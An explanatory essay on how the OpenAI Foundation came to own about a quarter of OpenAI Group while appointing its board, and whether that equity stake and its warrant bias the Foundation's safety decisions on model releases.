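# Foundations funded by equity in the AI company they are meant to hold accountable

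## How a charity came to own part of the AI company it oversees

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls and partly owns OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT. When the two took their present form in October 2025, the Foundation's stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board of directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of an AI model on safety grounds.

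The Foundation can therefore restrain OpenAI Group, but its grants depend on what OpenAI Group is worth. It is unclear whether the Foundation will use its power when doing so would make it poorer.

### Owning a company and controlling it

A nonprofit is a corporation without owners. It can earn money, but any surplus must go towards the purpose in its founding documents, not be paid out as profit. A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose is some public good, and a foundation, in the usual sense, is a charity that mostly makes grants to others. A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors stray from its purpose, so American states give that job to a public official. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit. For OpenAI those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG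 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The owners of an ordinary company hold shares in it, and a share normally carries two kinds of right. Economic rights entitle the holder to a portion of any profit the company pays out, and of the price if someone buys the company. Control rights give the holder power over what the company does, chiefly the power to choose its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Usually the two go together, so someone with a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of any payout and casts a tenth of the votes. But a company can separate them by creating one class of share for the votes and another for the money.

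The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors is separate from its 26% stake in the company. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, that power comes from a special class of shares, Class N Common Stock, and lasts as long as the Foundation holds them. The 26% stake is ordinary stock, the same kind that investors and employees hold. The Foundation could therefore in principle sell all of its ordinary stock and still choose the board. It could also give up the Class N shares and keep its ordinary stock, a decision that the agreement leaves to the Foundation's own directors.

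Most large foundations spread their endowments, the assets that pay for their grants, over many investments, so one company's bad year costs them little. The OpenAI Foundation's fortune is a stake in a single company, OpenAI. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to technical defences against AI risks. The money would come from the stake, and he presented it as a selling point that the better OpenAI does as a company, the more the stake is worth and the more the Foundation can give away.

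OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The form is fairly common. OpenAI (2025) cited its competitors Anthropic and xAI, and the clothing firm Patagonia, as examples. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's plans, only the shareholders would have any recourse if such a company grossly neglected its public purpose. That is one reason so many people cared whether a charity would control OpenAI Group or merely invest in it.

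### From laboratory to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no commercial arm. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) promised to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, and argued that researchers "free from financial obligations" could focus better on doing good. OpenAI's founders were themselves raising an early form of the worry about money and judgement.

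OpenAI needed more money than donations could provide. Donors pledged $1 billion at the start, but OpenAI (2024) later counted $137 million in cash donations, plus credits for computing time from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By 2019 the laboratory's leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

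In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could make money from it up to a limit. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

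*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the chain of companies through which the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company that ran, as general partner, the partnership in which outsiders invested. The same small company managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority interest. Control also mattered for tax reasons, because a federal appeals court had presumed that a charity working through a partnership is still mainly doing charity if it retains control. The investors' paperwork opened with a warning that the business might never make a profit, and OpenAI advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

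OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rule also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The rule did not cover the nonprofit's own financial interests.

From 2019 onwards, the nonprofit had a potentially vast financial interest in OpenAI, because the company hoped to create far more value than it would ever owe to investors. But that interest was remote. The nonprofit would receive nothing from the caps on investors' returns until investors had multiplied their money many times over, and its direct holding was small. Not For Private Gain, relying on reporting from 2023, put the holding at about 2%, though Aprill and colleagues could infer from a tax filing only that it was 50% or less. An ordinary rise or fall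 in the company's valuation therefore made little difference to what the charity could spend.

In November 2023 the board used its control rights to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the directors who voted him out had no financial interest in the for-profit companies. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft immediately moved to hire Altman. Within days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Aprill and colleagues remarked that the employees' protest letter might have meant more if the employees had not stood to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. If they are right about the motive, a board with no stake of its own lost to people who had one, so disinterested directors may not be enough to hold the company accountable.

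### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted more capital than its capped structure could attract. That December it explained that investors were willing to fund it, but at this scale they expected conventional shares. It proposed to turn its for-profit side into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation, hire a staff, and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

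Press reports in January 2025 put the proposed stake at roughly $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations was used. The campaign objected that the nonprofit would have no more say than any other minority shareholder and no explicit connection to AI safety.

The objection was serious, but the December plan would have largely removed the conflict between the nonprofit's financial interest and its duty to oversee the company by ending that duty. A charity that only owns shares in an AI company may be badly invested, but nobody relies on it to restrain the company.

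On 5 May 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Taylor credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would also become a large shareholder, and the profit caps would be removed. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but made less sense with many strong competitors. Everyone would now have stock instead, and the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. In September, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

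So the charity would have both power over the company and a large financial stake in it. OpenAI treated this combination as a strength. The reversal also replaced the nonprofit's claim on the profits of some extraordinary future success with stock, whose value rises and falls with the share price. Taylor wrote in October that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", which fairly describes the difference.

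### What the attorneys general accepted

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she set out to ensure that the safety mission would come ahead of the company's financial interests, that the nonprofit would keep control, and that it would get fair treatment in the deal, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. These aims conflict a little. An official who protects a charity's assets will naturally count a bigger stake as a better result, but a bigger stake also gives the charity more to lose when it restrains the company.

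The two states settled on overlapping conditions. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation, and on questions of safety and security its directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee that can halt releases belongs to the Foundation. California's agreement also requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group takes certain steps, including changing its stated mission, selling the company, and creating other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before it consents to some of the most serious changes, such as a change of control.

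Neither official formally endorsed the new structure. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, told Fortune that his office would not go to court to oppose the plan (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalization, replacing the old capped interests with ordinary stock.

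Not For Private Gain judged the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but a substantial step down from the previous structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business through the chain of companies described above. The nonprofit now chooses the directors who oversee the managers, and has a direct say only on safety and security. It also shares the power to remove directors, since two-thirds of the shareholders can vote one out, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote on this, a Foundation with 26% could block a removal unless about nine-tenths of the remaining shares supported it. That protection would weaken as its percentage fell.

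### Who owned what at closing

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Nolan valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. Together with the Foundation's $130 billion stake, this implies that the whole company was worth around $500 billion. Altman reportedly took no shares (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

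The Foundation held about a quarter of the economic rights and appointed all of OpenAI Group's directors, while Microsoft held a slightly larger share and had no right to appoint any. The Foundation appointed mostly its own directors. At closing, all of them except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would leave the company's board within a year.

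All these figures date from October 2025. The valuation has changed considerably since then, and each time OpenAI Group issues new shares to investors, it dilutes the earlier holders' percentages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's interests, including its warrant, at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said investors were buying into the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November 2026.

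The arrangement is little more than a year old and has little record, but other bodies have been in positions somewhat like the Foundation's for decades. Accounting firms audit the companies that pay them. The Ford Foundation and the Wellcome Trust each began with a large holding of one company's shares and eventually sold it, while many other foundations have kept theirs for generations. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and that company's largest source of income has long been Google, which makes a competing browser. Governments often own firms they also regulate. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, lets a Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of its board, on the understanding that the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

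## Whether charitable wealth can create a conflict of interest

The OpenAI Foundation's directors cannot keep any of its money. If OpenAI Group's shares double in value, the Foundation has twice as much to give to medical research, but the directors are no richer unless they own shares themselves. Calling the Foundation's shares a conflict of interest may seem odd, because the phrase usually suggests private gain, as when a doctor prescribes a drug and owns stock in its maker.

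### What the term means

Writers on conflicts of interest now use much of the vocabulary supplied by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) describes conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 National Academies report on medicine, builds on his work and defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such influence.

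The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or honest research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, fame and favours for friends, and are usually legitimate. A surgeon's wish to earn a good living becomes a problem only if it carries too much weight when she decides whether to operate. When the OpenAI Foundation decides whether to stop a release, its primary interest is the public's safety, or more broadly its mission of benefiting humanity. Its secondary interest is the value of its endowment.

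The philosopher Michael Davis sees the central problem with a conflict of interest as its effect on independent judgement, which it undermines. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineering professor who sits on a committee that awards research grants and wants to apply for one. The professor may mark down rival proposals without noticing, or may try too hard to be fair and mark them too generously. Davis concludes that not even the professor can know whose interest he or she will end up serving. By this reasoning, a Foundation director who was anxious about looking greedy might stop a model that was safe.

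None of this implies that anyone has done wrong. A conflict of interest arises from a person's circumstances, even if it never changes a decision. Fung and Thompson, in *Conflict of interest in government*, call it corruption when an official lets the secondary interest dominate. Rules on conflicts exist to reduce the risk of such corruption.

People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that money would never sway them. The National Academies think this misses the point, because outsiders can't see motives. Outsiders also can't always judge the decision itself until the damage has happened. This is a particular problem with rare disasters. If a company takes a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe, the catastrophe probably won't happen, and the decision will then look much like a prudent one.

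Some scholars think the concept of a conflict of interest has grown too broad. Rodwin argues in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that it had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and his successors reworked it. He worries that if ambition and friendship count as interests, every source of bias becomes a conflict. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help the OpenAI Foundation much, since its interest is an ordinary financial one, unusual only because a charity holds it.

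### An institution's conflict and a director's

Universities have faced conflicts of interest over their investments for decades. A university may own part of a drug or biotechnology company while carrying out research that could affect the company's value. A good result makes the university richer, even if the researchers own no shares. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) calls this an institutional conflict of interest and treats it as potentially just as serious as an individual's, even though the university will spend its gains on research, teaching and patients.

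A director's personal conflict of interest is separate from the Foundation's. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, has a stake that NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake* put at nearly $30 billion, so he would have a personal conflict if he had to decide whether to stop a release. Altman turned down equity and has no such stake, but after running the company for seven years he probably has other reasons to want it to succeed. A rule against directors owning shares would address interests like Brockman's, but the Foundation would still get richer when OpenAI did.

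The National Academies think that payments to an individual professional may cause more concern than payments that support a whole institution's work. But the Institute of Medicine points out that institutional conflicts can be harder to manage. Someone higher up who does not stand to gain can review a conflicted professor's decision, but when the university itself has the conflict, the people at the top may owe their reputations and jobs to its financial health.

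The Institute found that nobody inside an institution is entirely free of the institution's own conflict. It still recommended that the governing board oversee such conflicts, through a committee with at least one outside member, because board members are further from daily pressures than managers are. It considered this the best of the imperfect options. At the OpenAI Foundation, the board itself has to choose between protecting the endowment and acting cautiously. Only the attorneys general are above the board, and they can enforce the terms they agreed to but do not run the Foundation.

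### The argument, and what is wrong with it

The Foundation has two jobs, according to *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*: to give money away, and to be OpenAI's moral compass, especially on safety. The argument that the first job gets in the way of the second goes like this:

1. The Foundation can give away more when OpenAI Group's share price is higher.
2. Some decisions that would protect the public would lower the share price.
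3. The Foundation's directors want to give away more.
4. So the directors will tend to approve releases that they would stop if the Foundation owned no shares.

In the short run, the Foundation's grants depend only loosely on OpenAI's share price, although OpenAI advertises that they rise with it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* observes that much of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper and can't go straight out as grants. EconoTimes reported that the Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, which is roughly 0.025% of the year-end value of its interests in OpenAI. The shares could have lost half their value without forcing the Foundation to cancel any grants.

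To make future grants, the Foundation will have to sell shares, borrow against them or collect dividends, and it will raise less from any of these if the company is worth less. Since it has promised $25 billion as a first instalment, its directors have good reason to think about the share price now.

Some safety decisions lower the value of OpenAI's shares, but so do accidents. A dangerous model could ruin the company because customers would leave, victims would sue and governments might ban its products. One could therefore argue that the Foundation, with more than a hundred billion dollars at stake, should want OpenAI to be careful, and that its shares are a reason to trust the Foundation.

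For much everyday safety work, this seems right. If ChatGPT leaked its users' conversations or kept deleting their files, OpenAI would lose sales and its owners would lose money. But owners bear only the losses that reach the company. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to help plan an epidemic. Most of the people who fall ill will never have been OpenAI's customers, and they may never find out that a model was involved. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

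Even if the victims sue, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Under limited liability, a rule of company law, they do not have to pay the company's debts. If a company does more damage than it is worth, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining losses.

Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Suppose, for example, that a new model has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to that value and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the public $10 trillion and makes OpenAI's shares worthless. On average, the owners would gain about $37 billion and the public would lose about $100 billion.

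Owners who cared only about money would accept any chance of disaster below about 3.8%, the point at which their expected gain falls to zero. The threshold would be the same if the disaster cost $100 trillion, because they would already have lost all they could. The Foundation presumably cares about more than money. But its money was supposed to make it careful, and that money gives it no more reason to avoid a $100 trillion disaster than to avoid a smaller one that would also wipe out its holdings.

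The attorneys general evidently saw that safety can conflict with share value, since they told OpenAI Group's directors to ignore shareholders' returns on safety questions. Not For Private Gain's *November update* welcomed their recognition of the conflict but regretted that the requirement does not explicitly cover lobbying. For example, a law that made AI companies pay in full for the harm their models do would help protect the public but would probably lower the share price.

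**The directors want to give away more.** They can't keep the money, but one reason may be that people care about the standing of the institutions they run. Someone who helps lead a fund that pays for a cure will get a good deal of credit for it. A director who is indifferent to credit and simply wants sick people to get better also has a reason to want a bigger fund. The Foundation's conflict could therefore arise even among unselfish directors, whereas personal conflicts arise from selfishness.

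A better objection is that the Foundation is already so rich that more money would make little difference. It will presumably fund the best projects first, so each extra billion should do less good than the one before. That is plausible, but each extra billion may still do a lot of good. Another $10 billion would be more than 240 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025, and medical research can absorb very large sums. The directors also describe $25 billion as an initial commitment, which suggests they don't think the Foundation has enough.

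Foundations funded by equity in an AI company will tend to approve its releases. This might not be bad. OpenAI believes that its products help people, and if it held back while less careful companies grew, the world could become more dangerous. On this view, growth serves the mission, and an overseer should favour it.

All of that may be true, but it doesn't depend on the Foundation owning shares. An overseer who owned none could also conclude that OpenAI ought to grow. If the case for growth is good, a disinterested body can recognize that, and the Foundation's financial interest only adds a motive to believe the case when it is bad.

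The directors might also notice the temptation and try to correct for it, but as in the case of Davis's professor, nobody knows how much to correct by. They may also fail to notice it. In the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants seemed to believe their own biased assessments.

### How much extra harm the shares could justify

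A little algebra helps to show how large the effect might be. Suppose OpenAI Group wants to release an AI model, and an overseer has to decide whether to allow it. Let B be the expected benefit to the public and H the expected harm to people outside the company, both in dollars. An overseer with no financial stake allows the release if

B > H.

The Foundation also has its grants to think about. Let G be the amount by which the release would raise the company's value, and s the share of that gain that belongs to the Foundation. Let e be the good that each dollar of grants does, so that if e is 1, a dollar of grants does a dollar's worth of good. If the Foundation counts its future grants as a benefit of the release, it allows the release if

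B + s·e·G > H.

The shares add the term s·e·G. If s is 22% (a little under the Foundation's 26% at closing, to allow for dilution), e is 1 and G is $50 billion, this term is 0.22 × 1 × $50 billion. The Foundation would therefore tolerate $11 billion more expected harm than a disinterested overseer would.

A gain of $50 billion is plausible for a company of OpenAI's size. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which drew on CNBC's reporting, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its previous funding round, in March 2026. By November its valuation had risen by almost $400 billion, or about $50 billion a month, mostly through growth in value rather than new investment. If delaying a release by a month also delayed the company's growth by a month, it might cost the owners about that much.

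Suppose B is $40 billion. If H is $30 billion, both overseers allow the release, and if H is $60 billion, both stop it. They disagree only when H is between $40 billion and $51 billion. The Foundation's shares therefore affect the decision only in close calls, not when a model is obviously safe or obviously dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Assumption changed | Extra expected harm the Foundation tolerates |
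|---|---|
| None (s = 22%, G = $50 billion, e = 1) | $11 billion |
| Extra grants do little good (e = 0.2) | $2.2 billion |
| Extra grants do a great deal of good (e = 3) | $33 billion |
| The release is worth much more to the company (G = $200 billion) | $44 billion |
| The Foundation owns far less of the company (s = 2%) | $1 billion |

If the Foundation is too rich to make good use of more money, e is low and the problem shrinks. If it holds only 2% of the company, roughly what the nonprofit reportedly held directly before the restructuring, the problem almost disappears. G can also be negative. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of ruin would give the owners an expected loss of $15 billion, and the Foundation would be about $3.3 billion stricter than a disinterested overseer. Share ownership does make an owner careful in cases like this, where even the company should expect to lose from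 the release.

Compared with a $10 trillion disaster, $11 billion is equivalent to a change of about 0.1 percentage points in the disaster's probability. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. This is partly reassuring, because the effect of the shares is small compared with the directors' other uncertainties. But a director who wanted the release to go ahead could lower the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody, possibly not even the director, would be able to tell.

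### Bias, or a proper count of the good that grants do

Perhaps the Foundation would be right to tolerate the extra harm. Suppose a release would bring $40 billion of benefit and $45 billion of harm, and would also fund grants that do $11 billion of good. Humanity would come out $6 billion ahead. Since the Foundation exists to benefit humanity, it arguably should count the grants. Ignoring grants that would pay for cures could lead to more deaths.

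The National Academies call this kind of choice a conflict of obligation, in which someone has two duties, neither clearly superior to the other, and can perform only one. Their example is a doctor who must choose between keeping a patient's infection confidential and warning someone who might catch it. If grant-making and safety are both part of the Foundation's mission, it could argue that it has a conflict of obligation and must simply weigh one duty against the other. A rule requiring directors to consider only the mission would not obviously prevent this, since giving money to good causes is arguably part of the mission.

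This argument is good as far as it goes, but its weak point is e, the good that each dollar of grants does, because the Foundation estimates e itself. The conflict of interest can still affect that estimate, since the people making it gain standing from a larger fund and have every reason to think well of their own plans. The Foundation has also given away so little that there is hardly any record to check the estimate against. If the Foundation believes e is 3 when it is really 1, it will tolerate $33 billion of extra harm when the grants justify only $11 billion, leaving $22 billion of harm that the grants don't offset.

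An accurate value of e would also have to account for where the money comes from. If OpenAI's shares rise because customers leave Anthropic, then some of the Foundation's gain is a loss to Anthropic's owners, who might have given some of that money away. The benefit to the world is only the difference between what the Foundation does with a dollar and what its previous owner would have done with it.

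To tell proper accounting from bias, suppose another charity, equally good at making grants, owned the 22%. An impartial overseer who believed in counting grants would count that charity's grants too, and would tolerate the same $11 billion of extra harm. If the Foundation's directors would be stricter in that case, the grants matter to them partly because they are the Foundation's own.

The arithmetic also leaves out the fact that the people a dangerous model harms are mostly not the people a medical grant helps, and they have not agreed to the exchange. Medical ethicists take this concern seriously. In 2008 two associations of American universities and medical schools recommended that an institution with a conflict of interest over a study on human subjects should presume that the study ought not to be done there unless someone makes a compelling case for it. They knew that a university's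 profits pay for research and care, but did not think this justified letting it experiment on people in whose treatment it had a financial stake. Yet in a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, only 38% of the medical institutions that responded had a policy covering their own financial interests.

The Institute has a good explanation for the lag. When officials gain nothing personally, they can easily tell themselves that a decision serves the institution. Because this is plausible and often true, nobody looks hard at the cases in which it is false. Taylor's argument for the restructuring, that OpenAI's success would give the Foundation more to give away, is plausible in the same way.

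By the National Academies' criteria, the conflict is severe even if the Foundation's directors are entirely honest. The Academies judge severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. They recommend comparing the financial interest with the institution's budget, and OpenAI shares make up most of the Foundation's wealth. They worry more about long relationships than short ones, and the Foundation's relationship with OpenAI has no end date. They also worry about wide discretion, which the directors have because there is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model has to be. The possible harm extends to people all over the world, few of whom have any way to hold the Foundation to account.

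That doesn't settle what to do about it. Fung and Thompson warn that regulators can also overestimate the risk, typically because they discount the harm a prohibition would do. If the attorneys general had insisted that the Foundation take no stake in OpenAI Group and receive nothing in its place, the Foundation's judgement would have been more reliable, but it would have had about $167 billion less to give away.

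## What the OpenAI Foundation owns, and what it gains from growth

Of that $167 billion, about $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI Group at the end of 2025 and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, EconoTimes reported. The figures come from the Foundation's first tax return since the restructuring, which the New York Times obtained. By these figures, the Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

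The $26.8 billion is probably the value of the warrant, the Foundation's right to extra shares if OpenAI does extremely well. OpenAI listed only two financial interests for the Foundation when it described the new structure, the stake and the warrant. 凤凰网 also refers to warrants where EconoTimes refers to rights, but neither report links the figure to the warrant of October 2025.

### A smaller share of a more valuable company

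The year-end figure was nearly a year old when it became public in December 2026, and OpenAI had raised money twice in between.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), from investors who valued the company at $730 billion before their money was added. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion. By the end of March, the round had grown to $122 billion, and OpenAI (2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money.

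New shares reduce the existing owners' percentages but not the value of their holdings, provided the buyers pay a fair price. If the Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $730 billion, its stake was worth about $190 billion. If the whole $122 billion then bought new shares, the Foundation's stake became 22.3% of a company worth $852 billion, which is still about $190 billion. The Foundation would then get about 22 cents of each later dollar of growth instead of 26, though OpenAI also has $122 billion more to grow with.

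The 22.3% figure could be too high or too low, because OpenAI announced the new value of the stake but not the new percentage. Amazon promised $50 billion of the money, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. If OpenAI has not yet issued the shares for that $35 billion, the Foundation owns about 23%. But 26% of $730 billion is $190 billion, and OpenAI claimed only "over $180 billion", so earlier share issues may already have diluted the Foundation a little. A stake worth exactly $180 billion would have been about 21% of the company after the round.

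A table of OpenAI's shareholders that leaked in April listed the Foundation's stake as 25.8%. Parameter, a news site, noted that whoever made the table seems to have compiled it from public filings and private share sales. The table probably shows the stake from before the round, because 25.8% would be worth $220 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and OpenAI is unlikely to have described that amount as over $180 billion.

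In November OpenAI raised money again, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* attributed the figure to an unnamed source, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, confirmed it on television, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine put the round's eventual total at $15 billion. New shares worth $15 billion dilute existing shareholders by about 1%, so the Foundation probably still owns between 21% and 23% of the company.

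| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Foundation's percentage | Value of its stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $540 billion (estimate, if it still held 26%) | not stated | $140.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 21–23% (estimate) | over $180 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21–23% (estimate) | $260–290 billion (estimate) |

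These estimates leave out the shares that OpenAI gives its employees, which Interfax-Ukraine valued at $2.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about 0.2% of the company, so leaving them out makes little difference in one year, but the effect would add up over fifteen years.

So the Foundation's percentage has fallen by about a seventh, while the dollar value of its stock has roughly doubled. A 1% change in OpenAI's share price now changes the value of the Foundation's stake by more than $2.5 billion. For comparison, in March it promised to give away $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants to ensure AI ‘benefits all of humanity’* (2026). By December it had approved grants totaling that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 reported. Even that was a large increase from the $7.6 million it gave away in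 2024.

The Foundation could not sell all this stock at the November price. The investors in that round bought a little over 1% of the company, and the price they paid is used to value everyone else's shares. They may also have paid too much. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion, depending on the report, but raised half that amount at a lower valuation. In the third quarter, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion.

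Interfax-Ukraine described the November round as a step towards an initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, in 2027. A public listing would make the Foundation's shares easier to sell and give them a new price every day. If the Foundation stopped a release, its directors could then see the same day how much the shares had lost in value, which at present nobody would know until OpenAI next raised money.

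### How the warrant works

A warrant lets its holder buy shares at a set price, so it is worth using only if the shares rise above that price. Under the Foundation's warrant, OpenAI promises it "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". The further the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more equity the Foundation gets.

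On the plainest reading, only the price at the end counts, which would be in October 2040. Some accounts differ, such as Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, which describes a warrant that pays if OpenAI's valuation exceeds about $5 trillion "by 2040", although the site's own check found neither the amount nor the date in the source it had consulted.

If the price only had to reach the target at some point within fifteen years, a brief boom in 2031 would be enough, and the Foundation could keep its reward after a crash. If only the price at expiry counts, OpenAI has to meet the target in 2040. The Foundation then has a reason to care about earlier accidents, since a disaster that ruined the company in 2035 would leave the warrant worthless.

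The $5 trillion figure is also too low. It is ten times October's valuation of $500 billion, but the warrant depends on the price of each share, and there are now more shares. After the two funding rounds of 2026, a share price ten times October's would value the company at $5.7 trillion to $5.9 trillion, and further share sales would raise this. Taylor referred to a "valuation milestone", which may have contributed to the confusion.

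A tenfold rise over fifteen years requires growth of about 17% a year. By November 2026 the share price had already more than doubled, if one ignores any shares issued between October and February. Growth of 11% or 12% a year from then until 2040 would complete the tenfold rise, which is demanding for such a large company but not absurd.

OpenAI says the stake and warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. At closing, Microsoft owned slightly more than the Foundation, and new shares dilute both equally. So unless Microsoft sells shares, the claim depends on the warrant paying out.

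It is hard to say how much the warrant could pay, because OpenAI's description leaves out most of the terms:

- the set price, which is presumably ten times the price in October 2025
- the number of shares, and how this number rises with the share price
- whether the Foundation has to pay the set price in cash or simply receives shares worth the difference
- what happens to the warrant if another company buys OpenAI before 2040
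- whether the Foundation can sell the warrant or use it early

The tax return allows a rough guess at how many shares the warrant covers. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options, values an option using the current share price, the set price, the time left, interest rates and how much the share price tends to move. Suppose the $26.8 billion is the value of the warrant, the set price is ten times October's price and interest rates are 4%. If OpenAI's share price typically moves by 60% a year, the warrant would cover about 10% of the company. If it moves by 40% a year, it is less likely to reach the target, so the right to buy each share is worth less and the warrant would have to cover about 23%. The Foundation's accountants may have used another method, so this only suggests that the warrant is large.

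The warrant makes the Foundation more sensitive to the share price today, as well as in 2040. When a share price rises by 10%, the value of an option to buy the share normally rises by at least 10%. The warrant's $26.8 billion value therefore adds at least 19% to the effect of the $140.2 billion of stock. In the earlier example of a release worth $50 billion to OpenAI, this raises the extra harm the Foundation would tolerate from $11 billion to at least $13 billion.

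### Why a distant target rewards risk

A lower OpenAI valuation reduces the value of the Foundation's stock but doesn't always change what its warrant pays. If OpenAI ends up worth eight times its October value instead of nine, the stock would be worth $130 billion less, but the warrant would pay nothing in either case, just as it would if OpenAI went bankrupt.

Suppose OpenAI can choose between two plans. The steady plan is certain to multiply its share price by eight, which would make the Foundation's $130 billion stake worth $1,040 billion. The risky plan has an even chance of multiplying the price by twelve or by two, which would make the stake worth either $1,560 billion or $260 billion, an average of $910 billion. An owner that held only stock and wanted the most money on average would choose the steady plan.

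Now suppose the warrant raises the Foundation's holding from 26% to 31% if the price rises more than tenfold. (The five-point increase is invented, and further dilution is left out to keep the sums simple.) After a twelvefold rise, OpenAI is worth $6 trillion and the extra 5% is worth $300 billion. The Foundation has an even chance of getting it, so it adds $150 billion on average. This brings the gamble's value to $1,060 billion, which makes it worth more to the Foundation than the steady plan, even though it is still worse for OpenAI's other owners.

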